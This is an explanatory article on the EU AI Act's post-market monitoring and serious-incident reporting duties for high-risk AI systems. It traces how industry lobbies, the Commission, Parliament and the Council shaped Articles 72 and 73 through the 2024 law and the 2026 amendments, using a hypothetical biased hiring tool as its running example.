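# Post-market monitoring in the EU AI Act: what institutions and lobbies wanted and what became law

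## The duties after sale and the two rounds of negotiation

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, sets many requirements for high-risk systems, applies transparency rules to some others, and leaves the rest largely free of obligations.

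After a high-risk system is sold, its provider (the company or body that develops the system and supplies it under its own name) must keep collecting and analysing data on how it performs, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, and the system needs a new assessment if it changes substantially.

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I to the Act, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, or a safety part of such a product. Or it may serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include exam scoring, credit scoring and recruitment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a recruitment use.

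If a software company sells a tool for ranking job applicants to a supermarket chain, which uses it to draw up shortlists for its shops, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work (the 2021 proposal called it the "user"). If the chain had instead commissioned the tool from a contractor and put it into service under its own name, the chain would be the provider. The applicants, who have most to lose from a bad ranking, are neither. Most of the duties after sale fall on the software company, which has no direct contact with the applicants.

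### A product-safety law applied to software

The Act takes its structure from the New Legislative Framework, the body of EU product rules behind the CE mark on toys and electronics. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a Brussels trade association for the digital industry, described how the framework works in its first response to the Commission's proposal. Legislators set essential requirements in general terms. Industry and other interested parties turn these into technical standards within standardisation organisations, and companies that design to those standards count as complying with the law. In most sectors manufacturers check their own products, with exceptions such as medical devices. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules on products already on the market, step in only when a problem arises.

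This arrangement suits products that change little after they leave the factory, but software often changes. The provider can update a ranking tool overnight or retrain it on new data. Even an unchanged tool can get worse if the people and documents it deals with change, for example, when the chain opens shops in a new region or applicants start writing their CVs differently. The practical reason to check the tool again in use is that an assessment before sale cannot settle how it will behave two years later.

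DIGITALEUROPE saw the same mismatch but drew a different conclusion. It pointed out that companies can usually measure risks to health and safety, whereas risks to fundamental rights are more subjective and depend on the use. A provider cannot foresee every use of its system, or the data that others will feed into it or use to retrain it. DIGITALEUROPE also thought the CE mark made little sense for software. It warned that compliance costs would recur, because monitoring and reporting never stop and each substantial modification requires another assessment.

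The cost argument holds independently of the foresight argument, which supports monitoring after sale at least as much as it counts against the Act. If the software company cannot know in advance how its tool will treat applicants, somebody has to check afterwards. The foresight argument does cast doubt on whether the provider is the right party to check, because the supermarket chain holds the applications and shortlists and makes the hiring decisions.

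Checks after sale also matter more for a hiring tool than for many medical devices, because no outside body has to examine the tool before sale. The European Parliament and Council noted in the preamble to the 2026 amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, that biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that currently involve outside assessment bodies. The software company therefore assesses its own product, and use by real employers is the first test it does not control.

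### From one assessment to the next

The software company first carries out a conformity assessment. It checks its tool against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and compiles technical documentation, including the monitoring plan, which explains how it will track the tool after sale. Once the company has declared conformity and affixed the CE mark, it may sell the tool.

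Article 72 applies once the chain is using the tool. Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024) reproduces the Official Journal text, which requires the provider's monitoring system to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider therefore cannot just wait for complaints. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the data may come from deployers or other sources, so that the provider can judge whether the system still complies. For the ranking tool, the provider might check how often store managers overrule its rankings, or whether applicants over fifty have begun to drop out of the shortlists. A separate dispute concerned how far the Commission should prescribe the contents of the monitoring plan, and the 2026 law settled it in favour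 of guidance over a binding template.

Under Article 73, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), a provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the Member State where it occurred. The report is due once the provider has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and ordinarily within 15 days of learning of the incident. A German software company whose tool harms applicants in Spain therefore reports to the Spanish authority.

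The 2026 law changed who receives the reports for some systems. If the software company had also developed the general-purpose AI model its tool runs on (the kind behind chatbots), it would report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models. The AI Office must then promptly pass the information to the authority in the Member State of the provider or its legal representative.

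Correction is part of monitoring. Under the definition in Article 3(25), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* shows alongside the articles, providers collect experience to find out whether they must immediately take corrective or preventive action. A company that only collects and stores performance data has therefore not done all the monitoring required.

A change made after sale counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. Retraining the ranking tool on a schedule already covered by the original documentation would not normally qualify, but turning it into a tool that selects employees for dismissal would. These rules do not yet bind the supermarket's supplier in practice, because the high-risk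 requirements for hiring tools start to apply on 2 December 2027.

### Who makes the law and who lobbies

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, each work out a position on it. Negotiators from both then meet the Commission in closed talks called trilogues. Parliament and the Council must both formally adopt the agreed text before it becomes law. The Commission often adds detail afterwards through guidelines or binding measures such as implementing acts.

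Little can still be changed by the time of the formal votes. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) reports that members voted on the amending law through one compromise amendment containing the whole negotiated text. Two political groups had tabled fourteen other amendments, which could be voted on only if a procedural motion passed first, and Parliament adopted none of them. A lobby that wants different wording has to get it into the proposal, one of the two opening positions, or the text negotiated in the trilogue.

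DIGITALEUROPE took part in the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI before there was a proposal. Its 2021 membership list has almost ninety companies, including Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Huawei, Microsoft, Samsung, SAP and Siemens, together with national trade associations such as Bitkom in Germany, Numeum in France and techUK. The list also includes companies outside the technology sector, such as HSBC, Airbus and Bayer, as well as Workday, which sells personnel software. Some members are thus more likely to provide a hiring tool and others to deploy one, so they may have different interests in how duties are divided between providers and deployers. The association endorsed the Act's focus on high-risk uses and its detailed list of them, but objected to the breadth of the definitions, the burden on providers and the cost.

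Other business groups were prominent in the second round. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, summarised their positions:

- CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Intel and Meta, wanted the high-risk rules delayed to fixed dates.
- Connect Europe and GSMA, for the telecoms operators, asked for a longer delay, until one year after the technical standards were in place.
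- SMEunited, for small firms, wanted the start of the rules to depend on the availability of standards and official guidance. The European Digital SME Alliance called the proposal a step forward and asked for European preference in public procurement.
- Several business organisations wrote jointly in March 2026 that sectors with their own product-safety laws should find their AI requirements in those laws.

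CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE are not fully independent of each other. The five companies that Niestadt names as CCIA members were also on DIGITALEUROPE's 2021 list, where Meta appeared under its old name, Facebook.

The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and to looser rules on staff training and registration. Corporate Europe Observatory, which researches and campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its German partner LobbyControl called the wider package of changes an attack on digital rights. Amnesty Tech, part of Amnesty International, warned of weaker transparency, and the Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted to keep the registration and training duties. Shortly before the Commission published the proposal, civil society organisations and trade unions had asked it not to reopen the AI Act at all. The EU's data protection authorities, which are public bodies, supported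 the general aim but opposed several of the same changes.

Niestadt's briefing lists the monitoring template among the main proposed changes, but the template appears in none of the positions it summarises. The summary is selective, so some groups may still have cared about the template. The public dispute of 2025 and 2026 was mostly about dates, registration, training and sensitive data, and the changes to the duties after sale received less attention.

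### The two rounds

| Step | AI Act | AI omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Council position | 6 December 2022 | 13 March 2026 |
| Parliament position | 14 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| Trilogue deal | 9 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's final vote | 13 March 2024 | 16 June 2026 |
| Council's adoption | 21 May 2024 | 29 June 2026 |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | 8 July 2026 |
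| Publication | 12 July 2024 | 24 July 2026 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |

For the first round, the dates from December 2022 to May 2024 come from the reference site europeansources.info, and the dates of signature, publication and entry into force come from the Official Journal. During that round, post-market monitoring moved from Article 61 in the 2021 proposal to Article 72 in the law, and the reporting of serious incidents moved from Article 62 to Article 73. Position papers from before 2024 use the old numbers.

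The second round began because preparations for applying the Act were late. A product-safety law of this type depends on technical standards. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the service has since updated, the European standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Many Member States had also been slow to name their authorities. The Commission responded with the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (the AI omnibus), a law to delay and simplify parts of the Act.

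The Commission did so without a separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature". But it estimated that they would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. According to Niestadt, €222.75 million of this came from the change to staff training, up to €204 million from the delay of the high-risk rules, and €2.5 million from relief for mid-sized companies. These three items make up almost all of the total, so the Commission can hardly have expected much saving from dropping the monitoring template.

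The first round took more than three years and the second a little over eight months. The second had to finish before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced the deal on 7 May. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council's adoption was a formality and took place at a Luxembourg meeting of the ministers for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026). The law entered into force six days before the August deadline.

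Some official pages give the wrong dates for these events. The Parliamentary Research Service's timeline dates the adoption to 29 May 2026, and the Council press release on EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* page dates the proposal to 17 November and the deal to 6 May. The table takes the adoption date from the Official Journal, the proposal date from the proposal itself, and the deal date from the Commission's announcement.

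## The monitoring plan and who must collect the data

The software company has to decide what to monitor before the supermarket chain starts using its ranking tool, because the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. Point 9 of Annex IV to the Act, which lists what that documentation must contain, requires a detailed description of how the provider will evaluate the system's performance after sale, including the monitoring plan. An authority that later asks for the documentation can compare what the company promised with what it did.

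Under Article 72, the data must let the company judge whether the tool still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, so evidence that customers are satisfied is not enough. To check accuracy, the company might compare the tool's current error rate with the one it declared in the instructions for use. To check human oversight, it would need to know whether store managers ever read the applications at the bottom of the ranking or just invite the top five applicants.

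Where relevant, the company must also analyse how the tool interacts with other AI systems. If the chain uses another supplier's chatbot to question applicants first, the chatbot's mistakes reach the ranking tool as ordinary input, and neither supplier would notice them by testing its own product alone. The company uses the findings in its risk management, and they can lead to an incident report.

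### What changed between the proposal and the 2024 law

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained the core of the article. Parliament and the Council each changed some of the wording, and the 2024 law includes changes from both.

| Point | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the provider collects data | Actively and systematically | No such words | As proposed | Actively and systematically |
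| Data from deployers | Data that users provide | Data that users may provide | Data that deployers provide | Data that deployers may provide |
| Interaction with other systems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Other AI systems, devices and software | Other AI systems |
| Sensitive operational data of the police | Not mentioned | Exempt | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Template for the plan | Binding | Binding | Binding, within twelve months | Binding, by 2 February 2026 |

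Under the Council's exemption, a provider need not collect sensitive operational data from law-enforcement authorities that use its system. A private supplier has no obvious reason to hold details of live investigations. But mistakes by police systems can deprive people of their liberty, and the exemption leaves the police as the only party able to study that data.

Parliament had also wanted providers to look at devices and ordinary software, taking into account data protection, intellectual property and competition law. The final Act kept only the reference to other AI systems. A fault in the chain's personnel database could distort the rankings as badly as a faulty chatbot, but the clause does not expressly cover the database.

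The Council's "may" is the most important word in the table for determining who supplies the data. The provider must collect data on how its system performs, but Article 72 gives it no right to demand any from the deployer.

### Can the provider see enough?

Ten industry groups, including CCIA, the Information Technology Industry Council and the French association AFNUM, had already raised this problem in the *Joint Letter on the European Commission's Proposal for an AI Act* (October 2021). DIGITALEUROPE did not sign it. The signatories objected that monitoring would fall "almost entirely on providers", although suppliers of AI services often have "no visibility" into how customers build those services into their own systems. They said a supplier would often have to work with the customer to address a risk in a particular deployment. They were especially worried about general-purpose tools,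 and gave the example of an open deepfake-detection service that police forces might start using. They asked for a clearer division of roles but proposed no new wording for the monitoring article.

The objection is strongest for companies that sell their systems to others. It applies less well to some of the platforms represented by two of the signatories, Delivery Platforms Europe and Move EU. A delivery or ride-hailing platform that develops its own software for allocating jobs is both provider and deployer, so it can see everything it needs.

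What the maker of the ranking tool can see depends on where the tool runs. If it runs on the maker's own servers, the maker sees every application and every ranking, but does not learn whom the shops interviewed, whom they hired or how the new employees performed. If the chain runs the tool on its own computers, the maker may see nothing. The signatories were therefore largely right about the facts.

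The 2024 law deals with part of the problem through the deployer's duties in Article 26. The chain must monitor the tool in line with the instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider for the purposes of Article 72. The 2021 proposal lacked this link to the provider's monitoring. If the chain has reason to think that the tool presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the tool. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. The provider must design the logging to help with monitoring.

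A careful provider could write into the instructions that the chain should count how often managers overrule the ranking, broken down by age group, and report the figures every quarter. But the Act does not define "where relevant", and it sets no format or frequency for routine reports from deployers. In practice, much will depend on the sales contract. A small software company may struggle to persuade a large supermarket chain to accept such a clause, whereas a large supplier could impose it on a family business.

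The law also partly addresses the worry about general-purpose tools. Under Article 25, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes its provider. If the chain used an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, the chain, which has the data, would have to do the monitoring.

Checks for ethnic bias are harder because data on ethnic origin is specially protected. The 2026 law inserted Article 4a, which exceptionally allows providers and deployers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias. One condition, in the text that the Council of the European Union circulated after Parliament's vote, is that no other party receives or gains access to the data. On that legal basis, the chain could test its own shortlists but could not send the underlying records to the software company, though it could presumably share the overall result. The chain is best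 placed to find ethnic bias in its shortlists, but Article 4a does not require deployers to test for it.

### The template that went and came back

The 2024 law required the Commission to adopt an implementing act with a template for the monitoring plan and a list of the elements every plan must include.

In its *Digital simplification package* (June 2025), DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU to delete this obligation. It argued that a uniform template would stop providers from fitting their plans to their own systems and risks. It added that the procedure for implementing acts gives industry very little opportunity to contribute, so the template might not work in practice.

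The argument about fit has some force, since one form would have to cover credit scoring, exam marking and lifts. The complaint about procedure is a weaker reason for deletion, because the Commission could have consulted companies before drafting. With a binding template, small providers would also have known when their plans were complete, and authorities could have compared the plans of competing products.

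In November 2025 the Commission proposed to replace the template with guidance. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, it wrote that the EU should lay down uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and that providers would gain the flexibility to set up monitoring "tailored to their organisation". DIGITALEUROPE had made a similar argument five months earlier. But in the same recital the Commission also proposed to give up two other powers to adopt implementing acts, neither of them about monitoring, so it may have proposed the change as part of a wider effort to cut such powers rather than in response to DIGITALEUROPE.

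The Commission's draft set no deadline for the guidance. The Council presidency, held by the government that chairs the Council's meetings, proposed 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects 21 governments' replies from February 2026. Malta pointed out that the guidance would be due on the day the duties began, leaving companies no time to use it. Malta, Denmark and Slovenia asked for 2 June 2027 instead. Austria and France wanted the Commission to take the utmost account of the AI Board, where the member states are represented. Austria argued that the guidance would be of little value to providers unless the market surveillance authorities helped to set the criteria.

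France also wanted to delete the recital that justified dropping the implementing acts, arguing that these acts give national governments a direct say in decisions whose costs they mostly bear. But France accepted guidance in its own redraft of Article 72, and no government asked for a template in its comments on that article.

In March 2026, Parliament's two lead committees brought the template back. Their report, drafted by Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, added "a template with elements to be included" to the guidance. The negotiators' four-column table of 8 May 2026 shows how the deal came about by setting the three opening positions beside the agreed text.

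| Text | Instrument | Template | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 law | Implementing act | Binding, with a list of elements | 2 February 2026 |
| Commission proposal | Guidance | None | None |
| Council position | Guidance, with the Board's opinion | None | 2 September 2027 |
| Parliament position | Guidance | Yes, with elements to include | 2 February 2027 |
| 2026 law | Guidance, with the Board's opinion | Yes, voluntary | 2 September 2027 |

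Parliament got its template, and the Council got its date and the role for the Board. The negotiators dropped Parliament's reference to the elements of the plan. They also added the word "voluntary", which was in neither side's opening position, to what became recital 41 of the law, but not to Article 72. Its absence from the article makes little legal difference, since guidance does not bind providers anyway.

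DIGITALEUROPE therefore got rid of the binding template, but there will still be a non-binding one. Because the Commission will write it with advice from the national authorities, inspectors may well come to expect it, and a company that departs from it should be ready to explain why. Companies will also have less time to prepare. The 2024 law scheduled the template for six months before the high-risk rules were due to start, but the guidance is now due three months before they start for hiring tools.

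### A thinner description and the right to refuse logs

In February 2026, during the negotiations, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the proposed removal of the template. The association also wanted Annex IV(9) to stop requiring a detailed description of the monitoring system, and it wanted Article 72 and the future guidance to recognise that deployers may restrict or oppose the collection of data and logs. It argued that monitoring varies with the system, the setting and the deployer's requirements, and may involve confidential or security-sensitive processes.

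The legislators met neither demand in the law. Annex IV(9) still requires a detailed description. Small and medium-sized companies, and now also those that have just outgrown that category, may supply the documentation in a simplified form, but this relief depends on the company's size, not the kind of monitoring. In Article 72, the 2026 law rewrote only the paragraph on the plan and added nothing there about refusing access to logs. The Commission could still address this in its guidance.

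DIGITALEUROPE has a fair case for its demand about logs. A hospital or a bank has good reasons not to send a supplier detailed records of its patients or customers, and punishing a provider for lacking data that nobody would give it would be harsh. But an express right to refuse could leave Article 72 with little effect. The provider would have an excuse for not knowing how its tool performs, and the deployer would have no duty to find out for it. More than four years earlier, the joint letter had complained that providers could not see what their customers did, and DIGITALEUROPE was now asking the EU to accept this as a limit on providers' duties.

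Job applicants would be better protected if the companies in the chain had to calculate a few agreed figures and pass them on. The software company could then check, without receiving anyone's CV, whether older applicants were being left off the shortlists.

### Products that already have monitoring rules

Makers of regulated products, by contrast, objected to duplication. Medical device companies, for example, already need a surveillance system and plan under the EU's device rules, and did not want to run a second set for the AI inside the device.

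The drafters had foreseen this, and the 2021 proposal told such providers to build the AI elements into their existing plan. The Council wanted to accept the existing documentation as sufficient if the provider used the Commission's template. The 2024 law lets the provider choose to integrate the two, again using the template, as long as the result gives equivalent protection. The 2026 negotiators left this paragraph of the law unchanged, so it still ties integration to a template that recital 41 calls voluntary. The Commission will have to explain how the paragraph and the recital fit together.

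Industry wanted a more thorough solution. For products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment, the AI Act applies alongside the product's own safety law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of the Act, including Articles 72 and 73, does not apply directly, and AI requirements take effect only once the EU has written them into the product's own rules.

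In its 2025 paper, DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU to treat all Annex I products as it treats those in Section B. It argued that manufacturers did not know how the new AI standards would fit with those they already followed, and that the bodies that certify products were short of capacity. It cited an estimate by TEAM-NB, an association of medical-device certifiers, that only about 20 of 44 such bodies planned to also seek approval under the AI Act. This shortage is a serious problem for assessments before sale but has little bearing on monitoring, which the manufacturer carries out itself.

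In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B in a separate package of health legislation. DIGITALEUROPE wrote that the move "reflects sustained industry advocacy" and called for the same treatment for machinery and radio equipment. As a lobby group, it may overstate the influence of this advocacy because it has an interest in showing members that their fees are well spent.

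Parliament's position on the omnibus moved every law out of Section A, as DIGITALEUROPE had asked. Governments refused, and in the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 17 April, the presidency reported no support for "such a radical change in the regulatory architecture". It warned that the change would largely exempt medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future and leave different sectors with inconsistent rules.

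The presidency instead offered Parliament a package of guidelines on combining procedures, a way to switch off AI Act requirements that a product law already covers, and a narrower definition of "safety component" so that fewer products would count as high-risk. It suggested that governments might agree to move some laws from Section A to Section B, such as the Machinery Regulation, if Parliament wanted more. The final deal looks much like this fallback, with the Machinery Regulation moved to Section B and all the other laws left in Section A.

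The legislators justified the move by citing the "specific nature" of machinery and the risk of overlapping rules. They did not explain why the same reasoning should not apply to medical devices, which have at least as much sectoral regulation. The most likely explanation is political. Governments had rejected a general transfer but could accept machinery as a concession, and medical devices already had a separate proposal.

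Machine makers will still face monitoring requirements. The Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are binding measures that supplement or amend parts of a law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and, according to the text circulated by the Council of the European Union, must reflect Articles 72 and 73 as well as the requirements that apply before sale. Parliament's initial position was looser on monitoring than the final law. Its amendments on machinery and toys carried over only the Act's requirements for the system itself, such as accuracy and human oversight, and did not mention the monitoring article.

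Makers of the products left in Section A also got some relief, but little of it concerns monitoring. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that the corresponding AI Act duties can be limited. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the duty to have a quality management system with monitoring procedures, but it doesn't cover Article 72. Manufacturers of AI-based medical devices will therefore still have to meet both sets of monitoring rules, although they may use a single plan.

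## Reporting serious incidents

If monitoring shows that a high-risk system has done serious harm, the provider must report it under Article 73. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
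- serious harm to property or the environment

A hiring tool is unlikely to kill anyone or damage property, so its maker will mostly have to check whether it has led to unlawful discrimination. Under the Act's definition of a serious incident, harm to health or property must be serious to count, but a breach of fundamental-rights rules need not be. Read literally, the definition covers a case in which an employer unlawfully rejects a single applicant because of the tool.

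### How the duty changed between 2021 and 2024

| Point | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Included | Left out | Included | Left out |
| Breaches of fundamental-rights rules | Separate duty, for malfunctions only | Part of the definition | Part of the definition | Part of the definition |
| Who reports | Provider | Provider | Provider, or deployer if it identifies the incident | Provider |
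| Recipient, in the country of the incident | Market surveillance authority | Market surveillance authority | National supervisory authority | Market surveillance authority |
| Latest date after awareness | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 10 or 2 for some incidents |

The Commission and Parliament also wanted reports of incidents that might have led to harm. The Council removed these near misses, and the final law follows the Council. If the software company finds in testing that an update marks down women, and drops it before any employer uses it, the company doesn't have to report it. This spares companies from reporting every bug they catch in time, but it also deprives the authorities of early warnings. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because these are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

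The final law is broader on fundamental rights than the Commission's proposal. The proposal covered only malfunctions that breached fundamental rights rules, so a company could have argued that a discriminatory tool was working as designed and didn't need to be reported. The final definition covers any "incident or malfunctioning", which makes that argument much weaker.

The negotiators kept the proposal's 15-day limit and added two shorter ones that neither side had initially proposed. A provider has 10 days to report an incident if someone has died, and two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several Member States. Parliament did not get 72 hours as the general rule, but the two-day limit is stricter than what it had asked for. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also sets limits of 15, 10 and two days, but its two-day limit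 applies to serious threats to public health.

### A biased ranking tool, day by day

Suppose a German company makes the ranking tool and the supermarket chain uses it only in Spain. On day 0 the chain's personnel department finds that women whose CVs show a gap for maternity leave almost never reach the shortlist. The chain must immediately inform the German company, then any importer or distributor and the Spanish authority. It has to take over the German company's reporting duty only if it cannot reach that company.

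The software company now has to find out whether its tool is the cause. It could take last month's applications, remove the gaps from the CVs and run the ranking again. If the test on day 4 moves the same women sharply up the list, there is at least a reasonable likelihood that the tool caused their low rankings. The company must then report immediately and may not wait until day 15. Store managers made the final choice, but the definition includes indirect harm. If the tests are still inconclusive on day 15, the company can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

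It is less clear when the deadlines start. Article 73 counts the 15 days from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the deadlines as running once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one. This reading has some logic, because an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. But if the count began only when the provider had confirmed the cause, a slow investigation would postpone the deadline. The article also refers to when "where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. This probably means deployers that have to report for themselves, but a cautious provider would count from the day the deployer became aware.

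It may be harder to establish within 15 days whether the rankings were unlawful. Equality law lets employers justify some practices that put one group at a disadvantage, and courts can take years to decide such cases. Article 73 does not require a court ruling, so the software company has to judge its own product, and it has an interest in concluding that nobody broke the law.

The deadline could also be much shorter. If the chain uses the tool in Spain, France and Italy, and it disadvantages mothers in all three, the fault may well be a widespread infringement. The report would then be due on day 2, before the company had finished the test described above, and would have to go to the authorities of all three countries. Companies often sell the same software across Europe, so the two-day limit could apply to hiring tools more often than one would expect of an exception in the law.

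After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a guide on a website for software developers, therefore treats the duty as a matter of detecting incidents, escalating them and preserving evidence. The software company should save a copy of the faulty version before it retrains the tool, or nobody may be able to reproduce the rankings.

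The Spanish authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must pass the report to the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the rejected women about the incident. By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally requires an organisation that leaks personal data, such as the women's CVs, to inform the people affected if the leak puts them at high risk.

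### Overlapping reports and the single entry point

Industry complained mainly that companies could have to report the same event under several laws. In October 2023, during the first trilogues, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act trilogues* (2023) warned that manufacturers might face different monitoring regimes and "different and overlapping rules" on incidents, recalls and penalties.

The Commission's 2021 proposal already narrowed the reporting duty for medical devices and for credit-scoring systems supplied by banks. Their providers would have had to report only breaches of fundamental-rights rules. The 2024 law keeps the exception for medical devices and extends the one for credit scoring to all Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under EU law.

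If an AI-based scanner misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer must report the death under the device rules, but not again under the AI Act. If the scanner works so much worse for one ethnic group that it breaches equality law, the manufacturer must report that under the AI Act, to an authority the Member State has chosen for this purpose.

Makers of lifts and toys have no such exception. The Commission's new power to limit duplicate duties does not cover Article 73 either.

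In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE argued that AI incident reports would often overlap with those due under the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act (which covers the security of digital products) and NIS2 (the directive on the cybersecurity of important services). The Commission had just proposed a single entry point for reporting cyber and data incidents. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the AI omnibus to make this entry point the primary channel for AI incidents too, once it was running, and to avoid parallel notification routes.

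DIGITALEUROPE's argument for a single reporting channel is convincing for some incidents. If attackers break into the software company's servers, copy the CVs and manipulate the rankings, several laws may require reports on the same attack, and writing each one separately would take staff away from stopping it. A single channel would also help a provider that has to notify three countries within two days. But the maternity fault involves no attack and no leak, so the company would report it only under the AI Act. A shared portal would reduce paperwork, but it would not settle what counts as serious under Article 73 or align the deadlines.

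It need not weaken protection either, if the portal forwards each report to an authority that can deal with it. A cybersecurity agency, for example, may not know how to handle a report about biased shortlists.

The legislators did not include the idea in the AI omnibus. The agreed text circulated by the Council of the European Union leaves Article 73 itself unchanged. In the recitals, the legislators only express the hope that new technical standards will help companies avoid duplicate testing, documentation and reporting, but standards cannot merge reporting channels that separate laws require.

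This was not necessarily a rejection of DIGITALEUROPE's argument. The single entry point belongs to a separate proposal on data and cybersecurity law, the digital omnibus (COM(2025) 837). DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that amending the AI Act through that proposal would achieve the same result.

### The draft guidance

The 2024 law gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on incident reporting. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025, with a reporting template, and accepted comments until 7 November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

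Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists the purposes the draft gives for the reporting duty: early warning for authorities, accountability for providers and to some extent users, timely correction, and public trust through transparency. Article 73 serves public trust least well because it does not require anyone to publish the reports.

According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, the draft guidance clarifies definitions, gives practical examples and explains how the reporting duty relates to other legal obligations. The Commission also wants the guidance to fit with international work such as the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

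Some of the clarifications set a high threshold for what counts as serious harm. For property, the criteria described by Taylor Wessing include how important the damaged property was and whether the damage is permanent. For the environment, the draft refers to existing EU directives, which presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. A chemical spill that killed most of the fish in a river might therefore not count if the river recovered within weeks.

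DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports "broad industry criticism" of terms in the definition of a serious incident that the Act leaves undefined or describes vaguely, because companies cannot easily build reporting procedures around them. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article, raises the related problem of how to assess the threshold for "serious" uniformly, since the whole procedure depends on that threshold.

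The complaint is fair, but vague terms can also help companies. A careful provider may report too much to be safe, while a less careful one can decide that its incident fell below the threshold and not report it. Clearer rules would help the careful provider and make the other's failure to report harder to defend. For physical damage, the Commission can set the threshold using amounts of money or recovery times. Discrimination is harder to measure this way, and the guidance will help makers of hiring tools only if it specifies how strong the statistical evidence of bias must be before they have to report.

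### When the report goes to the AI Office

Under Article 75(1a), added in 2026, some reports go to the AI Office. The rule covers high-risk systems that run on a general-purpose model from the provider or another company in the same group, and high-risk systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

Even when a system is built on its provider's own model, national authorities keep control of AI in products covered by Annex I, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, and of certain systems supplied by police, border authorities and financial institutions. Hiring is not among these exceptions, so a large AI developer that sold a ranking tool built on its own model would report the maternity fault to the AI Office. A small company selling a similar tool built on somebody else's model would report the same fault to the Spanish authority, under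 the same deadlines.

The AI Office passes the information to the provider's home authority, which may not be in the country where the harm occurred. If the large developer had its European office in Ireland, the information would go to the Irish authority, even though the rejected applicants were in Spain. Article 75(1a) does not expressly require anyone to inform the Spanish market surveillance authority, although that authority still supervises the supermarket chain as a deployer. It would probably hear of the fault from the chain anyway. If it suspected a breach by the provider, it could ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it would act.

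The two groups of providers also face different penalties for failing to report. Article 99(4) of the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for the breaches it lists, but it does not list breaches of Article 73. National law therefore largely determines the penalty for most providers. The 2026 law lets the AI Office impose fines at the Article 99(4) level for breaches of any applicable provision, listed or not.

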